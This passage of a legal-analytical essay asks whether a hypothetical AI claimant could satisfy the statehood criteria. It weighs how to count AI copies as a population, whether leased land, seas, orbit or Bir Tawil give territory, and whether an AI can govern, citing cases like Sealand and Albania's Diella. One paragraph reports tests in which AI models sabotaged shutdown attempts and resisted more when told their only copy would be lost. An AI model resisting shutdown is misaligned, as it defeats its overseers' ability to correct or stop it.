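Moral status does not make a being part of a state's population. A French tourist in Nauru, for example, has full moral status but is not one of its 12,000 inhabitants. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) "very tentatively" propose two principles of non-discrimination. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, then neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence affects their moral status. Even if that is right and the copies are conscious, it would not make them anyone's population.

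Counting copies as inhabitants might also work against an AI claimant, because they would be inhabitants of the countries where they already run. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, a newsletter essay, treats digital minds, meaning AI systems that matter morally for their own sake, as part of the population that a government governs. It warns that a state that let a developer mass-produce them could soon be upholding the rights of only a small percentage of its population, and so lose its legitimacy. On this view, the copies claimant's 50,000 copies would be residents of 12 existing states and subject to their laws.

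Reading "permanent population" to mean only humans is the safer account of current law. A wider reading could arguably include some nonhuman beings, but none that would qualify seem to exist yet. Anyone judging a real claim should test it against both readings, because if it fails the wider one, there is no need to decide which reading is correct.

### One inhabitant or 50,000?

On the wider reading, the copies have to be counted. Philosophers disagree about how to count the minds, if any, in a language model, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey the main candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, approach the question from liability law and count by goals. These ways of counting give very different populations for a claimant to statehood made up of copies of an AI.

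| What counts as one inhabitant | The copies claimant's population |
|---|---|
| The model, as its weights define it | 1 |
| A physical instance: one piece of hardware running the model | However many machines are in use |
| A virtual instance: the model in one conversation or task, on whatever hardware | 50,000, if each copy has one task |
| A single pass through the model, which produces roughly one word | A new one for every word or so |
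| A set of copies that pursue the same goals | Anything from 1 to 50,000 |

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate because it is an abstraction, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. An abstraction also doesn't live anywhere, so a census could not record it as a resident of a territory. Hardware has a location, but an inhabitant identified with the hardware running a conversation could repeatedly cross borders mid-sentence, because a provider may process one step in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. Each machine also handles many other conversations at the same time.

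Jonathan Birch thinks nothing lasts beyond a single pass. Only the written transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass with the next, he argues, and the lasting character a user seems to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model carries over much more than the transcript. It stores internal results for each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses them to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions). They therefore prefer the virtual instance to the other established candidates, though they also take seriously two newer views on which the mind belongs to a persona, the character that the model adopts.

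Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single right answer to how many AIs there are. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels at which one can count, and Beckmann and Butlin read it as saying that the right level varies with the context. That seems sensible, since the answer depends partly on why one wants to know.

Arbel and colleagues ask whom to hold liable. In their opening story, a home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and other companies' systems join in. Three months later, the FBI calls because something in the swarm has been using a defence contractor's network. To explain whom the law should punish, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whose goals determine whether they count as one agent or two. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will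 not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one deters neither, so the law must treat them as one.

This method suits Article 1 better than the philosophers' candidates do. The population criterion exists so that a government has somebody to govern, and governing also works through rules and sanctions. But under this method, if all 50,000 copies want the same thing and none of them minds which copies get switched off, they are one agent, and the copies claimant has a population of one. To count as 50,000 inhabitants, they would have to want different things, and some of them might then not want a state.

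Experiments can test which of these describes a given system. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. When the researchers told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models resisted more. So some models' behavior seems to depend on whether other copies survive.

Asking the copies how many they are would not help much, because their answers might reflect little more than what their trainers had taught them. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training that gave models five different ideas of what "I" refers to, including the weights, the single instance and the whole family of successor models.

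### Twenty minutes each

If each copy stops after finishing a 20-minute task and a new one immediately replaces it, the population stays at 50,000 but turns over 72 times a day. That requires 3.6 million new copies a day, or about 1.3 billion a year. A human country of 50,000 people who all lived to 80 would need about 625 births a year to stay the same size.

Copies of an AI are not a permanent population, because each copy exists for less time than most airline passengers spend changing planes. Keeping the number of copies constant would not change this, just as an airport with 50,000 people in it at every hour for a century would still have no permanent population.

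A lineage of AI copies might count as a permanent population even though no single copy is permanent. The monasteries of Mount Athos in Greece have lasted more than a thousand years without births. Unlike passengers in an airport, each newcomer takes on the rule, property, debts and unfinished work of those who came before. Copies could do the same if each one started with its predecessors' records and honoured their commitments. If each copy started from the bare weights and remembered nothing, the lineage would not be a permanent population, because it would only be a program that somebody keeps restarting.

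Bostrom and Shulman give some support to the idea of a lasting lineage. They suggest that related AI instances could share rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did. Such instances might be more closely related to each other than a person is to their own self decades earlier.

However, comparing the copies to stages of one person's life makes it harder to show that they form a community. The more closely the copies are tied together, the more the lineage resembles a single, very long-lived inhabitant, and one inhabitant is not a community. If the ties are too loose, the lineage is many inhabitants, none of whom stays. Copies that share records and duties but have their own aims may avoid both problems. Members of human communities are roughly like this, and an AI claimant would have to show that its copies were as well.

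Interruptions matter less. Alexander and Simon argue that pausing an AI system does not end its existence as long as its weights and current state are preserved, so a population of copies could survive a month-long outage, just as Tristan da Cunha's population survived two years in England. But not every saved copy can count as a resident. Otherwise, a claimant that stored each copy when it finished would gain 1.3 billion dormant inhabitants a year and have more inhabitants than India in a little over a year.

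### A population made to order

Human populations grow slowly, but anyone with enough chips can create a population of AI copies within a week. A claimant could therefore make copies purely to meet the permanent population requirement.

The size of a population does not affect whether it meets the criterion. Nauru is a state with 12,000 people, so a claimant with 50,000 AI copies gains nothing by increasing them to five million. Numbers do matter in elections, and Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote, but Article 1 does not involve voting. Copying matters a great deal, however, when a claimant has no population and starts copies in order to have one.

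States have also used people to support territorial claims. In the late 1970s Argentina, which claims part of Antarctica, flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base there. In January 1978 she gave birth to Emilio Palma, the first person known to have been born on the continent. Under the Antarctic Treaty, such acts cannot strengthen a territorial claim. Elsewhere, governments have moved in settlers for equally calculated reasons, and after a few generations the settlers' descendants were a real population. An ulterior motive for settlement therefore does not by itself disqualify the inhabitants forever from counting as a permanent population.

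The judges in *Nottebohm* objected to a tie that existed almost entirely on paper, and the same objection applies here. One test is whether the copies would still be there, and still be dealing with one another, if nobody were claiming a state. Copies started in order to be counted as a population would fail this test, while copies that had spent ten years running a shared enterprise in one place would have some evidence of a real tie.

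Most copies will probably be tied to customers rather than to each other. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects that the most numerous digital minds will run on servers, and that in the median case most will be virtual friends, personal secretaries and computer game characters. Their numbers would depend heavily on how comfortable consumers are with such products. A game character runs in a rented data centre because someone, possibly on another continent, is playing the game.

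### How the three claimants fare

| Claimant | If only humans count | If AI systems can count |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre claimant | Fails | Fails with present systems, arguable with different ones |
| Island claimant | Passes | Passes |
| Copies claimant | Fails | Fails |

The data-centre claimant's 60 technicians are enough people, but they are there on contract and their homes are elsewhere. If they moved in permanently, brought their families and lived under the AI's rules, the claim would become borderline. On the wider reading, the copies in the building at least share a location. Alexander and Simon think persistent identity might be easier to establish in a robot whose own hardware holds its long-term memory, does all its thinking, serves no other system and cannot be backed up. A site full of such robots would have a better case than one relying on the technicians, but a 100-megawatt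 data centre built to run interchangeable copies is nearly the opposite of such a site.

An AI system that claims its copies as a population has no case if only humans count. If non-humans can count too, it can argue that its lineage of copies is permanent, and that argument might succeed. But a state's population must also be permanently settled in a particular place, and the copies run on servers whose owners could end the lease.

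The 3,000 islanders are a permanent population whether or not copies of an AI can also count as inhabitants, and the AI that governs them need not be part of that population. If copies do count, the islanders risk becoming a minority in their own state, because the AI could start 10,000 copies within hours using the island's power plant.

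## Defined territory and the land under a data centre

The second criterion is less strict than its wording suggests. A territory can be tiny, and it can be "defined" without having settled borders. Monaco covers about 2 square kilometres, the same as the data-centre claimant's site. But a state must govern some land, which is an obstacle for an AI because existing states already govern nearly all land.

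The 1929 award on when Poland came into existence arose from a dispute with Deutsche Continental-Gas-Gesellschaft, a gas company from Dessau. In December 1923 a Polish government committee had ordered the liquidation of the company's property. Poland relied on the Treaty of Versailles, which let the Allied powers liquidate German property on their own territory. The company answered that when the treaty took effect, in January 1920, Poland had no territory except what Germany had just ceded to it. Russia had not formally given up the rest, and nobody had yet fixed the eastern border.

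The arbitrators rejected this argument in *Deutsche Continental Gas-Gesellschaft v Polish State* (Tribunal Arbitral Mixte Germano-Polonais, 1931). They agreed that a state without territory was inconceivable, but did not require exact borders. They cited Belgium, whose border with the Netherlands had no legal basis until 1839, even though Belgium and Prussia had already agreed in 1836 to extradite criminals to each other. The arbitrators allowed that the missing border might have mattered if the property had been in the doubtful zone, but Poland had acted in Warsaw, the seat of its new government, which was undoubtedly Polish territory.

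Forty years later the International Court of Justice (1969) took the same view in *North Sea Continental Shelf*, a case about how Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the seabed. The judges remarked in passing that no rule requires a state's land frontiers to be "fully delimited and defined", and cited Albania, which had joined the League of Nations while parts of its border were unsettled. They also mentioned an established principle that being close to land does not give anyone title to it.

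A claimant to statehood needs a core of land that is clearly under its government, but its borders need not be settled. A data centre's fence marks a more exact border than Poland had in 1920, but some existing state presumably governs the ground inside it. Crawford regards territory as a part of government and independence more than as a separate criterion, and the data-centre case shows why, since an exact boundary doesn't establish who governs the land within it.

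### A lease is not a border

An AI claimant's most likely mistake is to treat its property rights as sovereignty. A deed or lease gives it rights only under the host country's law, even if its possession of the site is exclusive.

Sovereignty over land is different from a contractual right to use it. Max Huber, the arbitrator in the *Island of Palmas* case of 1928, described sovereignty as the right to exercise the functions of a state in a place to the exclusion of every other state. The United States claimed the island because Spain had ceded it by treaty along with the Philippines. Huber awarded it to the Netherlands, which had exercised authority there openly and for a long time. Since a treaty between two great powers could not outweigh a record of government, a contract with a landowner would not outweigh the host state's record of governing the land under a data centre.

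Even a lease between states that grants total control does not transfer sovereignty over the land. The United States has held Guantánamo Bay since 1903 under an agreement that gives it complete jurisdiction and control but acknowledges Cuba's ultimate sovereignty. The base is not generally considered American territory, let alone a state.

A lease could weaken an AI's case. If the AI later locked out the host state's police and tax inspectors, the host would produce the lease as evidence that the AI had agreed to let them in. The AI's claim would then depend partly on whether it had taken the land by force or held it under a treaty, and that question belongs to the law on how a claimant came to power.

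### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia's servers in a government data centre in Luxembourg, known as a data embassy, are probably the best protected foreign servers in the world. Estonia wanted its state to keep working if an attack destroyed or captured its computers at home. According to a factsheet from e-Estonia (2020), the government's digital promotion service, the site was to hold back-ups of ten sets of data, including the population register, the land registry and the court files.

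Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement with Luxembourg "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". He was wrong about the territory. The two governments signed the agreement in June 2017, and Luxembourg's parliament printed it with the bill to approve it, Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement* (2017). It does give Estonia a great deal:

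- The premises are inviolable. No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency.
- Luxembourg's courts cannot seize the equipment or search the data, which count as Estonian state archives.
- Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own.

But Estonia pays rent for the space. Luxembourg must protect the premises from intrusion or damage "within the territory of Luxembourg", and Luxembourg law applies where international and European Union law leave gaps. Either government can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice, which would be unusual if the space were Estonian territory.

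The memorandum submitted to parliament with the bill adds that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the agreement gives no one immunity. Embassy status would not have helped Sikkut's case, because an embassy stands on the territory of the host state, which has only promised to stay out of it. Estonia also doubted that the 1961 Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects embassies, covered a room of servers. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask, a legal adviser to the Estonian government, explains that Estonia negotiated its own treaty because it did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

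An AI that obtained the same terms would still have no territory, even though the local police could not enter its server rooms. The terms would also be hard to get. Luxembourg granted them to a state it already had diplomatic relations with, whereas the copies claimant has only ordinary rental contracts.

### Land that nobody claims

If governed land is unavailable, an AI might look for land that no state claims. The usual suggestion is Bir Tawil, about 2,000 square kilometres of desert between Egypt and Sudan. The British drew a straight border there in 1899 and an administrative boundary in 1902. Egypt relies on the first and Sudan on the second, because each country's preferred line gives it the Hala'ib Triangle, a larger and more valuable area on the Red Sea. The same line places Bir Tawil in the other country, so neither government claims it. In 2014 an American, Jeremiah Heaton, planted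 a flag there so that his daughter could be a princess.

There would be room for a data centre. Desert solar panels average about a quarter of their peak output, so supplying 100 megawatts around the clock would take roughly 400 megawatts of panels, covering about 8 square kilometres, and batteries for the night.

Under the traditional rules, a state could acquire ownerless land by occupying it, but a private explorer could acquire sovereignty only on a state's behalf, so Heaton gained none by planting his flag. A new state can, however, come into being on land outside any state's control. On the declaratory view, a settled community that really governed itself in Bir Tawil would have a territory.

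The claim that Bir Tawil has no owner is weak. Egypt's account of the border places it in Sudan, and Sudan's places it in Egypt. If they ever settle the dispute over Hala'ib along either line, Bir Tawil will go to whichever country loses Hala'ib. Its ownership is therefore undecided, and both possible owners have armies. Herders from the Ababda and Bishari peoples also use the area, and the *Western Sahara* judges held that land belonging to organised nomadic peoples was not ownerless. Every chip, battery and litre of cooling water would also have to cross Egypt or Sudan, so an AI could set itself up there only for as long as at least one of them tolerated it.

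Antarctica has far more unclaimed land. No state claims the sector between 90 and 150 degrees west, most of which is Marie Byrd Land, an area roughly the size of Iran. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the parties may not make new claims, and nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can create a right of sovereignty in Antarctica.

More than fifty states are parties to the Antarctic Treaty, including nearly all those with the ships and aircraft to reach Antarctica. Article X requires them to make appropriate efforts to ensure that nobody acts there against the treaty's principles. That duty would cover a claim by an AI, even if the AI argued that it never joined the treaty and so is not bound by it. A new claimant would have to land its equipment, generate power through months of polar night, and hold the site against these governments.

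### Platforms and the high seas

About half of the earth's surface is ocean outside any state's waters, but an AI system could not legally acquire any of it as territory. Under Article 89 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state can validly subject any part of the high seas to its sovereignty. An AI could not avoid this rule by arguing that the article covers only states. Until it became a state, it would have no sovereignty to extend over the water. If it became one, the rule would bind it even if it had not joined the convention, because the rule is also part of customary law.

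A platform at sea would not provide territory either. Under Article 60(8), artificial islands do not have the status of islands and have no territorial sea of their own. The coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over them within 200 nautical miles of land and on its continental shelf, which can extend further. These areas include most of the shallow water where anyone could afford to build. A floating data centre would count as a ship or something like one. If it flies a state's flag, that state has jurisdiction over it, and if it flies none, foreign warships may board it. The same rules would apply to a barge such as BlueSea, which was proposed to house AI computing.

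*North Sea Continental Shelf* explains these rules by treating a coastal state's rights over the seabed as an extension of its sovereignty over the land. A claimant based at sea with no land has no such sovereignty to extend.

*Republics of the Reefs* (Menefee, 1994) collects attempts to found countries at sea, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s, when coastal states had not yet made clear how far their control reached. The founders of Abalonia planned to sink a concrete troop ship in shallow water off San Diego as the base of a new country, but a mooring line broke and the ship drifted into deeper water. Two Italians built a platform called Isola delle Rose about 300 metres outside Italian waters. Italy ordered its demolition, and in 1969 Italy's highest administrative court upheld the order, partly because the platform permanently took a piece of the high seas out of common use.

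The most ambitious project, the Republic of Minerva, was on two reefs in the South Pacific. Its backers said they had spent more than $200,000. In 1972 the King of Tonga arrived with ministers, soldiers and convicts, who pulled down the republic's flag. Neighbouring governments supported Tonga. Menefee concludes that any future states of this kind will probably be breakaway pieces of existing countries or "catspaws" of governments with ulterior motives. An AI on a platform would presumably be suspected of being a catspaw.

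### The Sealand ruling

Article 60(8) does not expressly rule out a platform as the territory of a state. One court has had to decide whether one can qualify, because of Roughs Tower, a platform about seven miles off the English coast. Britain built it with two hollow concrete legs and a deck on top, and sank it onto the seabed during the Second World War to carry anti-aircraft guns. Roy Bates, who ran a pirate radio station, occupied it after losing a court case over his previous platform. On 2 September 1967, he declared it the independent Principality of Sealand.

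The following May his son Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a vessel working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged father and son with firearms offences, but the English court found that it had no jurisdiction, because the tower then stood outside the three-mile limit of British waters and Parliament had not extended the Firearms Act that far. The judge noted that Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to have a gun in Istanbul or Buenos Aires, but had not done so. Sealand's supporters have presented the ruling ever since as a finding of independence, but *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012), the fullest legal history of the place, shows that it was much narrower.

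Alexander Achenbach, a German who had drafted Sealand's constitution, brought the question of its statehood to court. He received a Sealand naturalisation document in August 1975, and a year later he asked the city of Aachen to confirm that he was no longer German, since Germans could lose their nationality by acquiring another. The city refused because Sealand was not a state. Achenbach appealed to the Administrative Court of Cologne, saying that 30 to 40 people lived permanently on the platform and that Ceylon, Paraguay and Cyprus were about to recognise Sealand.

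The court ruled against him on 3 May 1978. It held that a state needs a territory, a people and a government, and it found that Sealand had no territory. State territory must be part of the earth's surface, and the platform, as Menefee quotes the judgment, was "not situated on any fixed part of the surface of the earth". The concrete pillars connecting it to the seabed were not enough. The judges distinguished the platform from land that people reclaim from the sea with dykes, and from land that the sea has covered.

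Sealand also lacked a people. It had 106 nationals, most of whom only visited, and its 1,300 square metres could not have housed them all. The court would have reached the same result even if Bates had carried out his plan to make the platform ten times larger. It considered that a state involves a permanent life in common and has to meet people's needs from birth to death, including education and support in hard times. Sealand's nationals had joined for "their commercial and tax affairs" and otherwise lived elsewhere.

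Three months later Achenbach's lawyer, Gernot Pütz, landed on the platform by helicopter with a group of men, locked up Michael Bates and took control. Roy Bates gathered some friends, hired a helicopter and retook Sealand in a dawn raid.

The ruling binds no one outside the case, and its reasoning about territory is the weaker part. Grimmelmann accepts that the court's reading fits the usual meaning of "territory" but asks why it should matter whether the ground is soil or concrete if a place can support an independent community. There is no very good answer. Much of the Netherlands exists because of engineering, and the court seems to have drawn the distinction between a dyke and a pillar because it needed to. Béla Vitányi's *Legal Opinion about the International Status of the Principality of Sealand* (1978), which Sealand's side relied on, argued that the law of the time gave coastal states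 no general power over platforms unrelated to resource extraction. That argument was respectable in 1978, but the 1982 Convention has since given coastal states that power.

The finding on population is more convincing, though the court went too far in making a welfare state part of the definition. By that standard, many nineteenth-century countries were not states. But the court was right that people who share only a business interest are not a community, and it was generous to Sealand on the facts, since according to Grimmelmann the platform has rarely had more than four residents, and often one or two.

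Sealand's position worsened in 1987, when Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles, which put the tower inside them. Bates maintained that his declaration came first, but Robin Churchill, a professor of international law, told the legal news service Out-Law that this was "complete nonsense" and that British law applied to the tower.

Sealand has lasted for more than half a century because evicting its occupants was never worth the trouble. Grimmelmann found the minutes of a November 1968 meeting at which British officials discussed Bates. They thought his presence was undesirable, but he was doing no actual harm, and nothing justified using force or passing a special law to remove him. An AI whose host government had not yet bothered to cut off its power might also mistake this kind of tolerance for evidence of statehood.

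From 2000, a company called HavenCo ran servers on Sealand's tower and offered customers the protection of Sealand's law. Grimmelmann points out that if Sealand was not a state, this law existed only because Britain tolerated it, and HavenCo was just an expensive and impractical alternative to a data centre in London. HavenCo had closed by the end of the decade.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have recently moved from proposing orbital data centres to launching hardware for them. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a small satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip normally used in data centres on the ground, and Google announced that it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Orbit offers near-constant sunlight, but size is an obstacle. A 100-megawatt data centre would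 need about 0.3 square kilometres of solar panels and several hundred times the power of the International Space Station.

A new state would find it no easier to claim territory in space than at sea. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article VIII provides that the state that has registered a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and anyone on board. States must also authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. SpaceX sent its application to the Federal Communications Commission, a US regulator, and would have had to deal with American authorities no matter how autonomous the software on its satellites was.

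A server in orbit is therefore more closely tied to a particular state than a tent in Bir Tawil is. Even if no state registered the launch, the launching states would be liable for any damage the satellite caused, so they would have good reason to prevent it. Asgardia, a self-described space nation founded in 2016, put a satellite the size of a loaf of bread into orbit the next year and called it its territory. The satellite went up on an American rocket, with American permission, and burned up in the atmosphere in 2022.

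Even without the treaty, a satellite would make a poor territory, because it has no fixed place for anyone to live in or govern. One in low orbit circles the earth in about an hour and a half. The Cologne court found a concrete tower on the seabed too detached from the earth's surface, so it would have rejected a satellite too.

### States that lose their land

An AI with no land might cite Tuvalu to argue that territory is no longer essential. Tuvalu's highest point is less than 5 metres above the sea, and much of the country may become uninhabitable this century. In 2022 its foreign minister, Simon Kofe, announced that Tuvalu would build a digital copy of itself. In 2023 it adopted a new constitution under which the state will continue permanently even if it loses its physical territory to climate change. Australia accepted this position in a treaty with Tuvalu the same year.

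The International Court of Justice then gave the idea some support in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Several governments had argued for a strong presumption that a state continues to exist even if it loses all its land and its people have to leave. The Court answered that "once a State is established", the disappearance of one of its elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood" (quoted in Verfassungsblog). IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) highlights the importance of this answer for small island states.

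The opening words of that sentence defeat the AI's argument, because the judges were describing an entity that is already a state. They were cautious even about existing states, since "not necessarily" leaves open that statehood sometimes does end. Two years earlier, Gliboff had written in *Waterproofing Statehood* that international law strongly presumes that states survive, but that nobody had established whether this presumption covered a country under water. The opinion makes it more likely that it does, but does not suggest that an entity without territory could become a state.

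There are good reasons for this difference. Ending Tuvalu's statehood would take away its UN seat, its treaties, its fishing rights in a large part of the Pacific and its ability to protect its citizens abroad, all because of emissions that came almost entirely from other countries. Other governments and their companies also rely on agreements with it. Denying statehood to an AI that has never had land would not take away anything that anyone already had. Many legal statuses can be kept in circumstances that would not be enough to acquire them. A British citizen who moves to Spain for good remains British, but a Spaniard does not become British by living there.

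Lagmay's *Digital States* makes the bolder proposal that when a country's land has disappeared, a virtual place where its citizens meet and use government services should itself count as a defined territory. If this argument succeeded, it would help an AI, because it is hard to see why only countries that have lost their land could have virtual territory. The copies claimant could quickly build a virtual country with borders more precisely defined than those of an ordinary state.

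Territory lets governments divide the world so that people in a given place know whose police can arrest them and whose courts will hear their case. A virtual country does not do this, because its users are all still in real ones. Whoever controls the building that houses its servers can also shut it down. Estonia, which Lagmay and Gliboff both use as a model, provides most of its public services online, but it also has about 45,000 square kilometres of land. Gliboff proposes that existing island states move their governments online to keep their statehood. The Order of Malta, which has diplomats but no land, is not a precedent for a state without territory either, because most lawyers do not regard it as a state.

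### Which claimants have a territory

The data-centre claimant does not currently meet the territory criterion. Its 2 square kilometres would be enough land, but the site lies inside a country whose officials can enter it, tax it and disconnect it. Moving to a platform or into orbit would weaken the claim further. Its best chance would be on land where the host country's authority had ended, but it would then have to show that it had replaced that authority with its own, which is harder than securing the site.

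The claimant made up of copies falls even further short of the territory criterion. Buying land would not give it a defined territory, because a hectare in each of the 12 countries would amount to 12 small properties, each under a different government.

The island claimant meets the territory criterion if the AI's administration is the only one on the island. The land is natural, people live on it, and the shoreline is a clear border. If the AI runs the courts and police under a contract with a national government, however, the island remains that country's territory, and the AI is a contractor with unusually wide duties. The country that had governed the island would probably dispute its loss, because an isolated island with 3,000 residents can generate an exclusive economic zone reaching 200 nautical miles in every direction, or about 430,000 square kilometres of sea.

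## Effective government by an AI

The island claimant has a territory only if the AI's administration actually controls the island, so its case depends heavily on the third criterion. Article 1 lists only "government", but lawyers take this to mean effective government. The required level of effectiveness varies enormously, as the cases of Finland in 1918 and the Congo in 1960 show.

### Finland and the Congo

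The strict standard comes from a dispute over the Åland Islands, a Swedish-speaking archipelago in the Baltic. The islands and Finland had both belonged to the Russian Empire. When Finland declared independence in December 1917, the islanders held their own vote, and more than 7,000 of them asked to join Sweden. Sweden later called for an official plebiscite. In 1920 the Council of the League of Nations asked three jurists whether the matter was for Finland alone to decide. One of them, Max Huber, later decided the *Island of Palmas* case.

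The islanders' campaign had begun while Finland was still breaking away, so the jurists had to work out when Finland became a state. At least six governments, including Russia's, had recognised it by the end of February 1918. The League of Nations' *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920) held that recognition was not enough to make Finland a state. Finland was in a civil war. Revolutionaries had dispersed its parliament and driven its government from the capital, the army and police had split into opposing camps, and Russian and German troops had joined the fighting. The jurists concluded that Finland could not have become a state until it had a stable political organisation and its authorities could assert themselves throughout the country without foreign troops. They thought Finland began to meet these conditions in about May 1918.

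A Finnish reply, *The Aaland Question*, objected that Finland's civil war had been a short class war in which both Reds and Whites accepted the country's independence, and that Finland had in any case been a state since 1809. The objection has some merit, because people fighting over who will govern a country usually agree that the country exists. A second League commission sided with Finland in 1921 and the islands stayed Finnish, but lawyers still cite the jurists' test for new states.

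States were far more lenient with the Congo. It became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960, and its new prime minister telegraphed the United Nations the next day to ask for membership. The request was on the Security Council's agenda for 7 July (UN Security Council, *Eight Hundred and Seventy-Second Meeting*, 1960), and the Council recommended admission. By then Congolese soldiers had mutinied. Belgian troops soon intervened, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga declared its own independence. In mid-September China's delegate told the Security Council that he could not determine who the Congo's government was. *The Identity of Governments in International Law* (Pavlopoulos, 2024) cites his remark as an example of how uncertain such questions can be. Six days later the General Assembly admitted the Congo anyway. The crisis lasted almost five years, according to Africa Is Country's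 *How the Congo crisis reshaped international relations* (2017).

*The Secession of Katanga, 1960–1963* (McCormack and Thomas, 2014) describes a Congo that began to fragment almost as soon as it was independent. The breakaway province of Katanga had mining revenue, Belgian officers and arguably a more orderly administration than the national government. But no state recognised it, and its secession collapsed in January 1963 under pressure from UN troops.

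Crawford explains such differences by distinguishing the exercise of authority from the right to exercise it. Belgium had handed that right to the Congo's government, and no other state claimed the country, so other governments accepted very little actual control. Katanga was seceding from the Congo, which objected, so it could rely only on the control it had. *State Practice and International Law*, a report on unilateral secession, concludes that a declaration of independence achieves nothing by itself, and that a breakaway territory has to establish effective control and win recognition, especially from the state it is leaving. Finck thinks that recognition can make up for weak government in some legal settings, but never for a lack of independence.

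An AI governing an island would be in Katanga's position unless the country that owned the island agreed to its independence. If that country agreed and left the AI in government, other governments might accept a fairly unstable administration. The consent would have to come from someone with the authority to give it. The jurists discounted Russia's recognition of Finland, although it was the first, partly because Russia was in the middle of a revolution.

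### Five things to check

Nobody can observe "effective government" directly, but an observer can look for the separate things that a government does.

| Part of governing | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Residents change what they do after a new rule | A published constitution |
| Enforcing them | Police arrest people who have influential friends | A list of penalties |
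| Settling disputes | The loser of a lawsuit hands over the money or the land | A court with a website and no cases |
| Keeping rivals out | No other police force or army operates there without permission | Nobody has tried to enter yet |
| Lasting | The authority survives a strike, a blackout or a hated decision | A quiet first month |

Under the strict standard, a claimant needs all of these. A large shopping centre has rules, guards and a complaints desk, but it does not meet the standard because the local police can enter at any time.

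No rule sets how long a government has to last. The jurists were willing to date Finland's statehood from roughly the month its civil war ended, but they were writing two years later, when they knew the peace had held. Anyone judging an AI's claim in its first few weeks would lack that hindsight and should probably wait.

### Does a government have to be human?

Article 1 does not mention human rulers, and the Restatement accepts a government of any form. Courts have also been reluctant to add conditions. In a doctoral thesis on democracy in international law, Vidmar cites *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the judges of the International Court of Justice treated a state's freedom to choose its own political, social, economic and cultural system as part of its sovereignty. In 1990 the General Assembly voted 129 to 8 to endorse genuine elections while affirming the same freedom.

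Pavlopoulos, who studies how to identify the government of an existing state, describes a government as "a person or collectivity of persons" that claims to be one. This wording is weak evidence that states would reject an AI claimant, because he was summarising how they have treated juntas, exiled presidents and rebel councils, all made up of human beings. States have never had to rule on any other kind of claimant.

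A better objection comes from human rights law. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, to vote in genuine periodic elections and to have equal access to public service. An AI that held every office on an island indefinitely would deny residents most of these rights. But Vidmar notes that the article does not define how far a government must reflect the voters' will, and that many states would have refused to ratify a treaty that bound them to liberal democracy.

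A regime that violates Article 25 can still be a government, as many dictatorships are. Pavlopoulos finds that customary law does not require a government to be representative, legitimate, or willing to make the state honour its obligations. The third criterion therefore doesn't require human rulers. An AI could satisfy it by actually governing, which the world's best-known AI minister does not do.

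### Albania's AI minister

Unlike the AI cabinet of Sensay Island, Diella belongs to the government of a recognised state. It began as a virtual assistant on Albania's online services portal. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister who would handle public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

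Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the president's decrees. They argued that the government had invented a ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the constitution or existing law. The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, as reported in Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). It published its final decision a month later, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

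The Court ruled for the government, but on grounds that leave Diella with almost no claim to public power. The judges held that the disputed provisions had no normative character, meaning that they laid down no legal rules the Court could review. They also found that the case did not concern a specific constitutional office-holder whose eligibility they could examine. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that, on the Court's reasoning, the decrees created no new ministry. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reports that the judges also said using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

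Legally, then, Diella is a tool with a minister's title. Under the ruling, it cannot sign anything with legal force. If it picks the best bid for a road, an official who already has the power to award the contract must sign the award and take responsibility for it. Diella's title is therefore not proof that an AI already governs part of a country.

### Who has the last word

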